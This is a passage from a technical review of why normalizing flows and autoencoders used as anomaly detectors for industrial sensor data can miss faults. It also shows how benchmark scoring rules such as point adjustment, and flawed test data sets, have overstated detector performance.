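In the last row of the table, using the similarity directly as the score, without a flow, worked as well as SPEM or slightly better, which casts doubt on the flow's contribution. Even when Kim and Yoon removed the image and gave the flow only the noise, the AUC for house numbers was 0.99. The flow helped when they replaced the similarity with artificial values that separated the images less well. With house numbers as the normal data, SPEM then reached an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.76 for the similarity alone.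 But SPEM needs a good general-purpose network for measuring similarity, and a plant with its own arrangement of sensors has no obvious equivalent.

Osada and colleagues treated complexity as a separate variable instead of adding it to the log-density. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to two numbers per image, its complexity and the density of its z, and detected all the unfamiliar collections in their evaluation. This method would flag inputs that are unusually simple or complex for their density. An engineer could apply a similar method to sensor data by compressing each window to estimate its complexity, although the result would depend on how the compression program handles noise and slow trends.

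### What carries over to sensor data

The strongest evidence that flows work outside images comes from *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026), which tested a simple flow on 47 tabular data sets, whose rows have no order in time. The flow's average AUC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, compared with 0.772 for PCA. Its AUC fell below 0.5 on only one data set, where eight of the 13 other methods also did. Plain likelihood also outperformed the proposed remedy, a typicality test.

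Kim and colleagues give two reasons why images differ from tables. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a small disadvantage per value adds up. Table features also depend on each other less than pixels do. To test the effect of size, the researchers reduced images to fewer and fewer independent components. With a flow trained on CIFAR-100, the AUC for house numbers rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. That is still worse than chance, so size explains only part of the problem.

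Sensor data can behave more like tables or more like images, depending on how the monitor reads them. A single reading from SWaT has 51 values, about the size of a row in a table. A window of 60 readings, the length that GANF and MTGFlow use, has 3,060 values, almost as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Neighbouring values in the window are also strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Windowed sensor data thus have both properties that Kim and colleagues blame for the failures on images.

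Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026) report the most direct test on time series in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*. They trained a flow on a synthetic four-channel signal, then changed the signal's frequency in one place and its amplitude in two. With the threshold set at the highest anomaly score in training, the likelihood detected the frequency change but missed both amplitude changes, because the flow placed the altered readings in regions of high density.

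Their remedy checks a whole stretch of z values at once. If the plant is normal, these values should look like a sample from the normal distribution that the flow learned, so a statistical test compares the two and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The test found all three changes. It might also flag a frozen channel, because the channel's z values would bunch together, but Baumgartner and colleagues report that flat signals remain difficult because the flow is hard to calibrate on them.

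Baumgartner and colleagues recommend running the test on a window whose length is on the order of the cube of the number of channels. For their four channels, this is 64 readings, the length that worked best. For SWaT's 51 channels, it is about 133,000 readings, or 37 hours at one reading per second, so an operator would have to test small groups of channels separately.

On real benchmark data, plain likelihood did better than the new test. Baumgartner and colleagues scored the methods on 1,080 sequences, using a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall at all thresholds. On single-channel data, likelihood scored 0.41, PCA 0.42 and the new test 0.34. On data with several channels, the scores were 0.35, 0.31 and 0.29. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks contain mostly brief spikes, which likelihood detects well, and few lasting changes in the shape of a signal.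 If so, the benchmarks are a poor test of how well a method detects quiet faults.

None of these studies shows a flow failing on a real plant as completely as Glow failed on house numbers. GANF and MTGFlow had AUCs well above 0.5 on SWaT and WADI, so most of the attacks lowered the density. But the AUC is an average over all the anomalies, and it can be high even if one kind of fault raises the density. MTGFlow could have an AUC of 0.848 on SWaT even if a tenth of the anomalous windows had a higher density than every normal window, as long as the AUC for the rest was 0.94.

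An engineer can test for this weakness without waiting for a real fault. They can replay a normal recording with one channel held at its last value, then again with that channel's fluctuations halved, and see whether the anomaly score rises, stays level or falls.

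## Why autoencoders can reproduce faults they never saw

Unlike flow monitors, most autoencoder monitors rely on reconstruction error, which assumes that the network will reproduce unfamiliar readings badly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes this assumption as widely adopted, but notes that expressive autoencoders sometimes reproduce unfamiliar inputs with low error. According to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the error should ideally rise wherever the density of the training data falls. Ordinary training, which uses only normal windows, does not enforce this.

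### From a straight line to a line with one bend

For linear models, the assumption is provably false. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, revisit a result from 1988. If the columns of a matrix V are the directions that PCA retains, the model reproduces a reading x (written as a row) as xVVᵀ. Now take any weighted sum of those directions, a = cVᵀ. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and

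aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero however large the weights c are, so some readings arbitrarily far from the normal data are reconstructed perfectly. The overheated vessel's reading at (6, 6) was one of them. A linear autoencoder has the same weakness because, at its optimum, its encoder is VC and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C, and their product is VVᵀ whatever C is.

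If a linear model retains d directions out of n channels, a fault in a random direction has on average d/n of its squared size inside the retained subspace, where it adds nothing to the reconstruction error. This fraction is one half when the code is half the size of the input. Real faults aren't random, and a fault may lie almost entirely inside the subspace if it preserves the usual relations between channels, such as a rise in every temperature at once.

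Most modern networks get their nonlinearity from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The smallest such autoencoder has a single unit and a vector w of length 1:

x̂ = w · max(0, w · x)

For a reading x = cw with c positive, w · x equals c, so the output is cw, which is x. This holds for c = 1,000,000 as well as for c = 1.

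For the two thermometers, w is (1, 1)/√2, and the network reproduces (6, 6) and (600, 600) exactly. It turns (−6, −6) into (0, 0), but it does the same to healthy readings below the mean. Training therefore adds a constant b that moves the bend below the lowest normal reading:

x̂ = w · (max(0, w · x + b) − b)

If normal readings extend from −3 to 3 along w, b = 3 is enough. The network then reproduces (−6, −6) as about (−2.1, −2.1), with a squared error of 30, so the monitor catches a vessel that is far too cold but misses one that is far too hot. Training from other random starting weights might produce −w instead, and the monitor would do the reverse. Both versions have the same error on normal data, so the engineer could not tell them apart without testing them on faults.

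Larger ReLU networks can behave similarly. Far enough from the data in any direction, units stop switching on or off, so the network is linear from there on. The reconstruction error stays low in that region if the decoder still approximately inverts the encoder.

### Searching trained networks for blind spots

Bouman and Heskes looked for such regions in trained networks, starting with two-channel data. They drew 100 points from one bell-shaped cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, and 100 from a noisy parabola. Most of the autoencoders had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 nodes, but a deeper one for the parabola had layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 nodes. Bouman and Heskes then mapped the networks' error over the whole plane.

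With ReLUs and a single cluster of normal data, the network reproduced points in an area well outside the data almost perfectly, and better than points in much of the area the normal data occupied. When the normal data lay along a parabola, these well-reproduced outside areas were larger. With two clusters, the network also had an area of low error in the gap between them.

Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, did not extrapolate beyond the training data when it formed a single cluster. With two clusters, they had a strip of low error across the gap between them. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks. *Latent-Insensitive autoencoders for Anomaly Detection* (2021) compromises by limiting only the code, keeping each number in it between −1 and 1, and reports that unbounded units such as ReLUs tended to perform poorly for the code.

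Bouman and Heskes ran a larger test on handwritten digits, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal data. The autoencoder had two convolutional layers on each side and a code of only two numbers, so they could scan the codes in a grid. They decoded each code into an artificial image, passed that image through the autoencoder and measured the error. One artificial image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as much. When they trained on 0 and 1 instead, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for normal images.

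This proves that the blind spots exist, but not that real faults fall into them. The decoder produced the test images, so they contain only detail that a two-number code can hold, whereas real handwriting contains much more. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the network and tested it on real images of the other seven digits. Its AUC was 0.866, so it usually ranked an unfamiliar digit as more suspicious than a normal one.

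The blind spots are also unpredictable. Bouman and Heskes found them with some choices of digits and random starting weights but not others, and some disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. One low-error region at the edge of the data contained only slanted 1s, which a user would want the monitor to accept. Bouman and Heskes advise checking a trained network by searching for codes that decode to abnormal inputs the network reproduces well, using gradient descent when the code is too large for a grid search. In a plant, an engineer would still have to judge whether the equipment could reach each state the search finds.

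### A circle with a one-number code

Blind spots can also lie among the normal data, and normal readings can have large reconstruction errors. Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) showed both effects in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, a study of searches for new particles. Their simplest example encodes points on a circle, like Kramer's, as a single number. A plant's readings can form such a loop when two tanks fill and drain out of step, because the levels return to their starting values at the end of each cycle.

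Malthouse's objection to Kramer's network also applies here, because a continuous encoder must give some distant points on the circle the same code. As a point moves once around the circle, its code rises from its minimum to its maximum and then falls back, passing through the same values again. The decoder can reproduce only one of the two arcs correctly, and training makes the incorrectly reproduced arc as short as possible.

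Batson and colleagues trained a network with 64 nodes on each side of the code, using evenly spaced points. The error at the break was about 1,000 times the typical error, although the points there were as normal as any others. The break's position depended on chance, and the arc with high error shrank very slowly with further training.

If a break covers 1% of normal readings, the large errors there raise the 99.9th-percentile threshold, as the rare cleaning cycle did. A fault elsewhere on the loop then has to produce an error as large as those at the break before the monitor reacts.

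When Batson and colleagues made one part of the circle rare in the training data, the break moved there, because a large error on few points adds little to the training loss. Rare readings then scored as anomalous, which looks like successful detection. But the network needs only one break. Suppose the training data omit two separate arcs of 20°. The network can put the break in one, but the decoder is also continuous, so it has to connect the two ends of the other. On a circle of radius 1, even a straight line between those ends stays within 0.015 of the missing arc, so the squared error there is at most 0.0002, compared with up to 4 at the break.

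Batson and colleagues saw this with an autoencoder that compressed points on a sphere to two numbers. They removed a band around the equator from the training data. The network usually failed at one point on the equator and reconstructed the rest of the band with low error.

They then simulated a search for an unknown particle. Each event consisted of 12 numbers, the energies and momenta of three particles, but physical laws left only five free to vary, so they used a five-number code. They trained the autoencoder on events outside a narrow range of masses and tested it on events from the middle of that range. The reconstruction errors on these events had almost the same distribution as those on normal events. A threshold of 0.01 would have caught 0.07% of the unfamiliar events and flagged 0.03% of the normal ones. Larger and smaller codes did not help.

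If an autoencoder trained only on data from a plant at 50% and 100% load can also reconstruct the states in between, a healthy change to 75% load causes no false alarm. But the monitor may then miss a fault that holds the plant in one of those states.

### Simple data against complex data

The circle also helps explain why an autoencoder trained on one kind of data may detect another kind as anomalous, but not the reverse. If the normal data cover only a short arc, training doesn't require the network to learn the rest of the circle, and it reproduces the opposite side badly. If the normal data cover the whole circle and a fault confines the plant to a short arc, the network has already learned that arc. When the break covers 4% of normal readings and the arc lies elsewhere, the AUC is about 0.48, slightly worse than chance, because only the normal readings include the large errors at the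 break.

*Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) reports a much stronger asymmetry in simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Jets from light quarks and gluons concentrate most of their energy in the centre of the image, while jets from top quarks are more complex, with three prongs. The team trained the same autoencoder, with a 32-number code, on 100,000 images of one kind and tested it on both. It detected complex jets with an AUC of 0.912 after training on simple ones, but its AUC was only 0.365 when the roles were reversed, which means it mostly ranked the anomalies as more normal than the normal data.

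Training on complex jets did improve their reproduction and worsen that of simple jets, but not by enough. The network reproduced a few very bright pixels well and mostly ignored the dim ones, which contributed little to the squared error at first. Simple jets have fewer pixels to get wrong. Finke and colleagues tried to correct this by brightening the dim pixels:

| Pixel scaling (Finke and colleagues) | AUC, complex jets as anomalies | AUC, simple jets as anomalies |
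|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Square root | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Fourth root | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every non-zero pixel set to 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The fourth root made the two directions nearly equal but lost much of the original performance. None of these networks detected simple jets better than counting the non-zero pixels did, so the improvement came mostly from a new bias rather than a better model of complex jets.

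Yamaç and colleagues found that simpler photographs were also easier to reconstruct. A variational autoencoder trained on sharp images reproduced strongly blurred ones with roughly a ninth of the squared error it made on sharp ones, and its AUC for detecting blur averaged 0.13. A plant monitor could likewise miss a fault that makes the readings smoother or quieter.

Finke and colleagues recommend repeating any test with the normal and anomalous data swapped. An engineer could train one network on steady operation and test it on start-ups, then train a second the other way round. If only the first network detects the unfamiliar regime, the score probably depends on complexity.

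### How large to make the code

An autoencoder whose code is too small discards some normal variation, which raises its error on healthy readings, while one whose code is too large can also encode faults and so reproduce them. According to *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025), one might expect detection to work best when the code has as many numbers as normal operation has independent ways to vary.

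Suppose a plant has ten channels and normal operation varies along three directions, with variances of 4, 2 and 1. The other seven directions contain only sensor noise, with a variance of 0.05 each. A fault moves the plant 1.5 units away from normal, spread evenly over those seven directions. For a linear autoencoder, the squared error summed over channels behaves as follows:

| Numbers in the code | Mean normal error | Standard deviation of normal error | Rise caused by the fault | Rise in standard deviations |
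|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 2.25 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.29 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Making the code one number too small harms detection more here than making it six numbers too large. But a fault concentrated in a single noise direction would add nothing to the error once the code included that direction. As the code grows in the table, the error on normal data falls steadily while detection first improves and then gets worse, so an engineer can't choose the code size by minimising that error. Similarly, updates during operation can lower a monitor's error while making detection worse.

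Nonlinear networks follow this pattern less strictly. When Yamaç and colleagues enlarged the digit network's code from two numbers to nine, its AUC rose from 0.866 to 0.893. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) argues that a suitably small code prevents the network from copying every input. This is correct, but Bouman and Heskes found blind spots with a two-number code, so preventing the network from copying every input is not enough to eliminate them.

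An autoencoder does not always need a small code to detect anomalies. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) removed the bottleneck by widening the code or adding shortcuts from the encoder to the decoder. With CIFAR photographs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, their best network without a bottleneck had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.696 for the best one with a bottleneck. A network without a bottleneck could copy every input with zero error, but training does not necessarily reach that solution.

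A larger code doesn't reliably repair a break either. A two-number code removes the break for a circle that lies in a plane, but if the data has only two channels, it also lets the network copy any input. Batson and colleagues still found poor reproduction on some more complicated shapes when they added extra numbers to the code. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* proposes giving the code the same shape as the normal data, such as a circle for a cycle, but this requires knowing the shape in advance.

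### Unnoticed faults in the training data

So far the training data have contained no faults, but an engineer who selects normal periods from old recordings may overlook one. As with a rare cleaning cycle, learning to reconstruct that fault then greatly reduces the training error. If fault windows make up 1% of the training data and have a squared error of 9, compared with 0.05 for normal windows, they contribute about 64% of the total error.

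In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues measured the effect of attack data in the training set on SWaT. They trained 11 detectors on normal data, then trained them again after adding randomly chosen attack readings labelled as normal, equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the original data. They kept the test data and the data for setting thresholds the same, and averaged each result over three runs.

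With clean training data, an LSTM autoencoder had the highest F1, 0.881. Adding 1% of attack readings to the training data cut its F1 to about 0.44. A plain autoencoder fell more gradually, from 0.867 to about 0.57 with 10% of attack readings. PCA started lower, at 0.813, but never lost more than 0.045. Adding modest random noise to some of the normal training readings instead hardly changed the results.

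PCA's stability is expected because a fault that shifts 1% of the readings by three units adds only about 0.09 to the variance in its direction, which is rarely enough for PCA to retain that direction. A flexible network can learn to reconstruct a small separate cluster while reconstructing the other readings almost as accurately as before.

The figures may overstate the danger when the fault in the training data differs from the later one. For the plain autoencoder, the team split the readings at random, so a reading added to the training data and a test reading could come from the same attack, a second apart. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when a fault in the training data occurs again. The LSTM autoencoder's sharp fall may partly be due to jumbled training windows, since randomly chosen readings don't form a continuous recording. The team also set all thresholds using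 labelled attacks, which few operators have.

### Memory, denoising and scoring the code

Researchers have tried to restrict what autoencoders can reproduce while keeping their advantages. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MemAE, an autoencoder with a memory, which is a list of codes that the network learns from normal data and then keeps fixed. MemAE compares the code of a new input with every stored code and gives each stored code a positive weight that increases with similarity. It sets the smallest weights to zero, rescales the others to add up to 1, and decodes the weighted average of the stored codes instead of the input's own code.

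MemAE weights each stored code by the exponential of a similarity score between −1 and 1, so the largest weight is at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. It then removes the small weights. Without this step, every stored code would contribute to every output, and a complicated mixture might reproduce a fault.

A weighted average of the stored codes can't lie outside their range. If the codes all represent normal temperatures, a simple decoder can't produce (6, 6) from them, so memory prevents distant extrapolation. But the autoencoder could still mix codes from two normal regimes and reproduce a state between them.

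Gong and colleagues reported consistent but mostly small gains:

| Data and measure (Gong and colleagues) | Plain autoencoder | MemAE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, AUC | 0.962 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, AUC | 0.571 | 0.609 |
| Video of a walkway, AUC | 0.917 | 0.941 |
| Video from 13 scenes, AUC | 0.697 | 0.712 |
| Network connection records, F1 | 0.934 | 0.964 |

None of these data sets comes from an industrial plant. Bouman and Heskes also object that memory makes the network harder to train and much worse at reproducing normal data.

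Sakurada and Yairi found denoising helpful, but it works only near the normal data. It does not train the network on regions that the noise never reaches, such as (6, 6) when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. In the digit experiment by Yamaç and colleagues, denoising gave only a marginal gain.

Yamaç and colleagues therefore added a penalty when the output is too close to the disturbed input, which raised the AUC from 0.893 to 0.897. Training a second autoencoder on the codes of the first raised it to 0.909, and a further penalty that favours sparse codes raised it to 0.928. The second autoencoder was most useful for the digit 1, which the first reproduced well although it had not been trained on any. The code for 1 still differed from those for 4, 5 and 7, and the second autoencoder reproduced it badly. The digit 8 had a large error in the image but a small one in the code, so a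 monitor needs both errors.

A detector can also estimate the density of the code. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes an early example, DAGMM, which trains an autoencoder and a density model together to catch anomalies that have low reconstruction error but lie in low-density regions. For (6, 6), the error is zero but the code is far from all the normal codes, so the density reveals the fault. This brings back a check like T² alongside SPE, although the density can also mislead, as it did with flows.

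Gong and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.937 for DAGMM on the network records, barely above the plain autoencoder's 0.934. On a set of heart-rhythm records, Yamaç and colleagues list F1 scores of 0.50 for DAGMM and 0.51 for MemAE, both below the 0.53 of isolation forest, an older method without a neural network. Bouman and Heskes add that an anomaly can have the same code as normal data, and then only the reconstruction error can reveal it.

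Conventional high and low limits on each channel are a simpler protection against distant extrapolation, because a reading far enough from all normal data must have at least one channel outside its limits. They do not help with faults that fall between normal regimes, where every channel may be within its limits and the autoencoder may reproduce the reading well.

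## Scoring rules and test data that overstated performance

By 2020, researchers were reporting F1 scores above 0.9 for new detectors on some of the standard data sets. Other researchers then found that random numbers could outscore most published detectors under the usual scoring rule, and that a single line of code could find many of the faults in the test data.

### Counting a whole fault as found

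Point adjustment is a scoring rule that counts every reading in an anomalous stretch as flagged if the detector flags any one of them. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with a variational autoencoder for monitoring web applications, arguing that one alert during a fault is enough for an operator to act. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (2023) reports that OmniAnomaly and USAD were both evaluated with it.

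Suppose a test recording has 10,000 readings, including ten faults of 100 readings each, and a detector flags 5% of all readings at random. It flags about 50 of the 1,000 faulty readings and 450 of the 9,000 normal ones. The chance that it misses all 100 readings of a given fault is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so with point adjustment it gets credit for about 994 of the 1,000 faulty readings:

| Scoring | Faulty readings found | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
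|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 50 | 450 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| With adjustment | 994 | 450 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Recall rises because one lucky flag is enough to find a fault, and precision rises because that flag counts as 100 correct ones while each false positive counts once. Flagging only 3% of readings gives an even higher F1, about 0.86. Longer faults are even easier to find by chance. If the recording contained a single fault of 1,000 readings, flagging 0.5% of readings at random would find it 99% of the time, with an F1 of about 0.98.

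Point adjustment also raises the scores of detectors that work. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. An adjusted F1 of 0.85 could therefore come from a useful detector or from noise.

### Random scores and untrained networks

In 2022, Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, compared seven published detectors with three substitutes that had learned nothing. The first gave every window a random score. The second used the size of the input itself as the score, and the third was a recurrent autoencoder with random weights. They used SWaT, WADI, records from 28 server machines and two sets of NASA spacecraft telemetry. For each method they used the threshold with the best F1:

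| Method (Kim and colleagues) | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| Random score | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| Size of the input | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |

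With point adjustment, random anomaly scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five data sets. The exception was the server data, where the faults are shorter. Without adjustment, the random scores did about as well as an alarm that never switches off.

On the spacecraft data, the trained detectors also did little better than an alarm that never switched off, which would get unadjusted F1 scores of 0.19 and 0.23 on the two sets. OmniAnomaly's unadjusted scores were 0.207 and 0.227, while its adjusted scores were 0.899 and 0.805.

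The untrained autoencoder does well because its reconstruction error is roughly the sum of the squared inputs. Its random weights are small, so its output is close to zero whatever the input. If the engineer has rescaled each channel to mean 0, the sum measures how far the channels are from their usual values, much like a set of single-variable control charts. Without adjustment, GDN outperformed both this network and the size of the input, used as an anomaly score, on four data sets. None of the other six detectors did so on more than one.

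The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Kim and colleagues took many of the detectors' scores from earlier papers and reproduced the others, and different teams prepare the data differently. But the earlier papers generally reported the scores each team considered best, so these differences are unlikely to explain why an untrained network matched the detectors.

Kim and colleagues proposed restricting the adjustment rather than dropping it, because some SWaT readings labelled as part of an attack look like normal operation, and scoring every reading separately can therefore underrate a good detector. Their rule adjusts a labelled stretch only if the detector has flagged more than K% of it. In the worked example, a random detector would almost never flag over 20% of a fault, so with K set to 20 its F1 would return to 0.07. On SWaT, averaging F1 over all values of K gave 0.88 for a trained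 autoencoder and 0.41 for random scores.

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022) keeps the adjusted F1, partly because it correlates with a newer measure, the volume under the ROC surface. This defence is weak because later tests found that random scores can do well on the newer measure too. Kim and colleagues found little relation between adjusted and unadjusted F1 in published results, with correlations of −0.59 on SWaT and 0.41 on WADI, each based on only a handful of methods.

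An untrained network can also score well without any adjustment, as Hartung and colleagues showed in their 2023 comparison on the Tennessee Eastman simulator. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) repeats that such a network exceeds 0.93 on the simulator, but credits the finding to *Lightweight Long Short-Term Memory Variational Auto-Encoder for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Fährmann, Damer and colleagues, 2022). The 2022 paper evaluates its detector on SWaT and WADI, so the 2023 comparison appears to be the original source.

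The network's F1 score in 2023 was 0.9333. An alarm that was always on would get the same score if seven-eighths of the test readings were faulty. The simulator also suits a network that only measures the size of its input, because the simulated faults are step changes that last for the rest of a run.

### Faults that one line of code can find

Better scoring can't help if the test data are unsuitable. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined four popular collections, from Yahoo, the software company Numenta, NASA and the team behind OmniAnomaly, and criticized them on four grounds.

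Wu and Keogh first argued that many of the anomalies are trivial, meaning that one line of basic MATLAB code can detect them. A typical line flags a reading if it differs from the previous one by more than a fixed amount. Slightly longer versions compare the jump with the recent average and spread of jumps. Such lines solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, and a fixed limit was enough for 193 of those. Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best settings for each series separately, so their result shows that the anomalies are easy to separate from normal data, but not that one fixed rule would find them in new data.

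The second criticism was that anomalies are far too common. In three of the NASA series, a single anomaly takes up more than half the test data. Wu and Keogh argue that each test series should ideally contain exactly one anomaly, so that a detector only has to locate it and its answer is either right or wrong.

Wu and Keogh also found anomalies that the test data left unlabelled. In one NASA series, a signal freezes three times in much the same way, but only one freeze is labelled. A detector that found all three would score worse than one that found only the labelled one. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand labels five events, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven others that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day.

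Their last criticism was that anomalies often occur near the end of the recording. Many real machines run until they fail, so the recording stops soon after the fault. In many of the Yahoo series, a detector that always flagged the last reading would have a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh concluded that researchers should abandon all four collections and discount earlier comparisons that relied on them. They knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning outperformed much simpler methods, though they acknowledged that such evidence might still appear. They also released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each.

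Their 2020 paper did not cover the industrial testbeds, but Keogh included SWaT among the flawed data sets in a later talk, *Irrational Exuberance*. SWaT's labels give the wrong start and end times for some attacks. Its documentation notes that other attacks did not work as intended, yet most researchers score them as attacks.

Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room*, partly defend the older data, arguing that a trivial anomaly can still belong in a benchmark because sophisticated methods fail on some of them. The frozen NASA signals support this. A one-line rule that looks for three equal readings in a row catches them, but a frozen sensor can have a low reconstruction error and a high density, so detectors that rely on either measure can miss it. Such series are useful for checking whether a neural network misses simple faults, even though they are a poor test of whether a plant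 needs one.

Liu and Paparrizos also criticise the UCR archive because real recordings usually contain more than one anomaly, and labelling only the most prominent one can leave others mislabelled as normal. For plant monitoring, a more serious limitation is that each UCR series has a single channel, so the archive cannot test whether a detector can identify a change in the relationship between two sensors' readings. Detecting such changes was the original reason for replacing separate control charts with PCA.

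### Why scoring each reading misleads in industrial control

Abandoning point adjustment would create a different problem, because an unadjusted F1 gives more weight to longer faults. Boggia and colleagues count 35 anomalous stretches in SWaT's test data, with an average length of 1,560 readings. The longest has 35,900 readings, or about ten hours of operation, and makes up about 66% of all the anomalous readings.

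A detector that flagged only this stretch, with no false positives, would have a recall of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.79, despite missing the other 34 stretches. Kim and colleagues' untrained network had the same F1. A second detector that flagged the first 100 readings of every stretch, also with no false positives, would detect all 35 immediately but have an F1 of 0.12, because it would flag only 3,500 of about 54,600 anomalous readings.

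An operator would much prefer the second detector. With point adjustment, its F1 would be 1 and the first detector's would still be 0.79, which ranks them correctly. Point adjustment fixes a fault in the unadjusted score, but it does so by giving random flags the same credit as useful ones.

Precision has a similar problem when it is calculated per reading, because it ignores how false positives are grouped. On SWaT, 600 false positives in a row would interrupt the operator once, for ten minutes. The same number spread out one at a time over four days would cause 600 interruptions, about one every ten minutes.

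### Measures that count faults instead of readings

Event-based measures count each fault once, as either found or missed. In the worked example, the random detector would find ten faults and raise 450 false positives, so its F1 would be about 0.04. Range-based measures compare flagged stretches with labelled ones and give partial credit for overlap. They can also reward early detection or penalise a detector for flagging one fault in many fragments.

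*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F1 when one warning per fault is sufficient. This score combines the share of faults found with the precision calculated before any adjustment. The random detector scores 0.18 with it instead of 0.81. A stricter form of point adjustment also limits the delay by counting a fault as found only if the detector flags one of the fault's first k readings. When k is five, the random detector finds only 23% of the faults.

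Some newer measures are also flawed. The affiliation F1 gives higher scores to flags that are closer in time to a fault. Liu and Paparrizos tested it on short synthetic examples and found that good and bad predictions received similar scores. A prediction that came entirely before the anomaly still scored 0.95.

Liu and Paparrizos preferred a measure called VUS-PR. It plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, adds a tolerance zone around each labelled stretch, and averages the area under the curve over different zone widths. A detector that is slightly early or late therefore loses little. A detector that assigns random scores gets a VUS-PR little higher than the share of anomalous readings, which is low when faults are rare.

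*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random anomaly scores could still rate well under the newer measures on six benchmarks, including the UCR archive. A single random attempt seldom did. Even under the affiliation F1, the most vulnerable measure, it reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of series.

The result changed when Lyu made several random attempts and kept the best, as a researcher might when running a detector with different random seeds. Under the affiliation F1, the best of three random attempts passed this mark on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 passed it on 98%. Under measures based on the ROC curve, including the ordinary AUC, it took about ten attempts to pass on a quarter. Results under VUS-PR and the K% rule hardly changed, with one exception when the number of attempts was large. An AUC is therefore still informative if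 it comes from a single run that was not picked as the best of many.

### How the detectors rank under better scoring

Liu and Paparrizos used VUS-PR in TSB-AD, a benchmark they published in 2024 with 40 detectors and 1,070 series from 40 data sets. They used part of the data to choose each detector's settings and the rest for the comparison. Their results include these averages:

| Method (Liu and Paparrizos) | Several channels | SWaT only | One channel |
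|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional forecaster | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PCA | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| USAD | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Single bell curve | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

On multichannel data, PCA performs as well as the best neural detectors. On single-channel data, PCA applied to windows ranks first, and the plain autoencoder is far behind. But on SWaT, the plain autoencoder scores highest of the 23 methods in the multichannel comparison, which is the best evidence for reconstruction-based detection in these results. Anomaly Transformer, a much more elaborate network, ranks last in both the multichannel and single-channel comparisons.

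The benchmark provides less evidence about density methods because it does not include a normalizing flow. The closest method included fits a single Gaussian to the data while giving little weight to outliers, so its score is a robust version of Hotelling's T². On SWaT, this method ranked second, behind the autoencoder.

TSB-AD probably favours faults that existing detectors can find. When Liu and Paparrizos turned the channels of larger data sets into separate series, they kept only those on which at least one detector scored well. They also used detectors to help judge label quality. This filtering removes bad labels but can also remove subtle faults.

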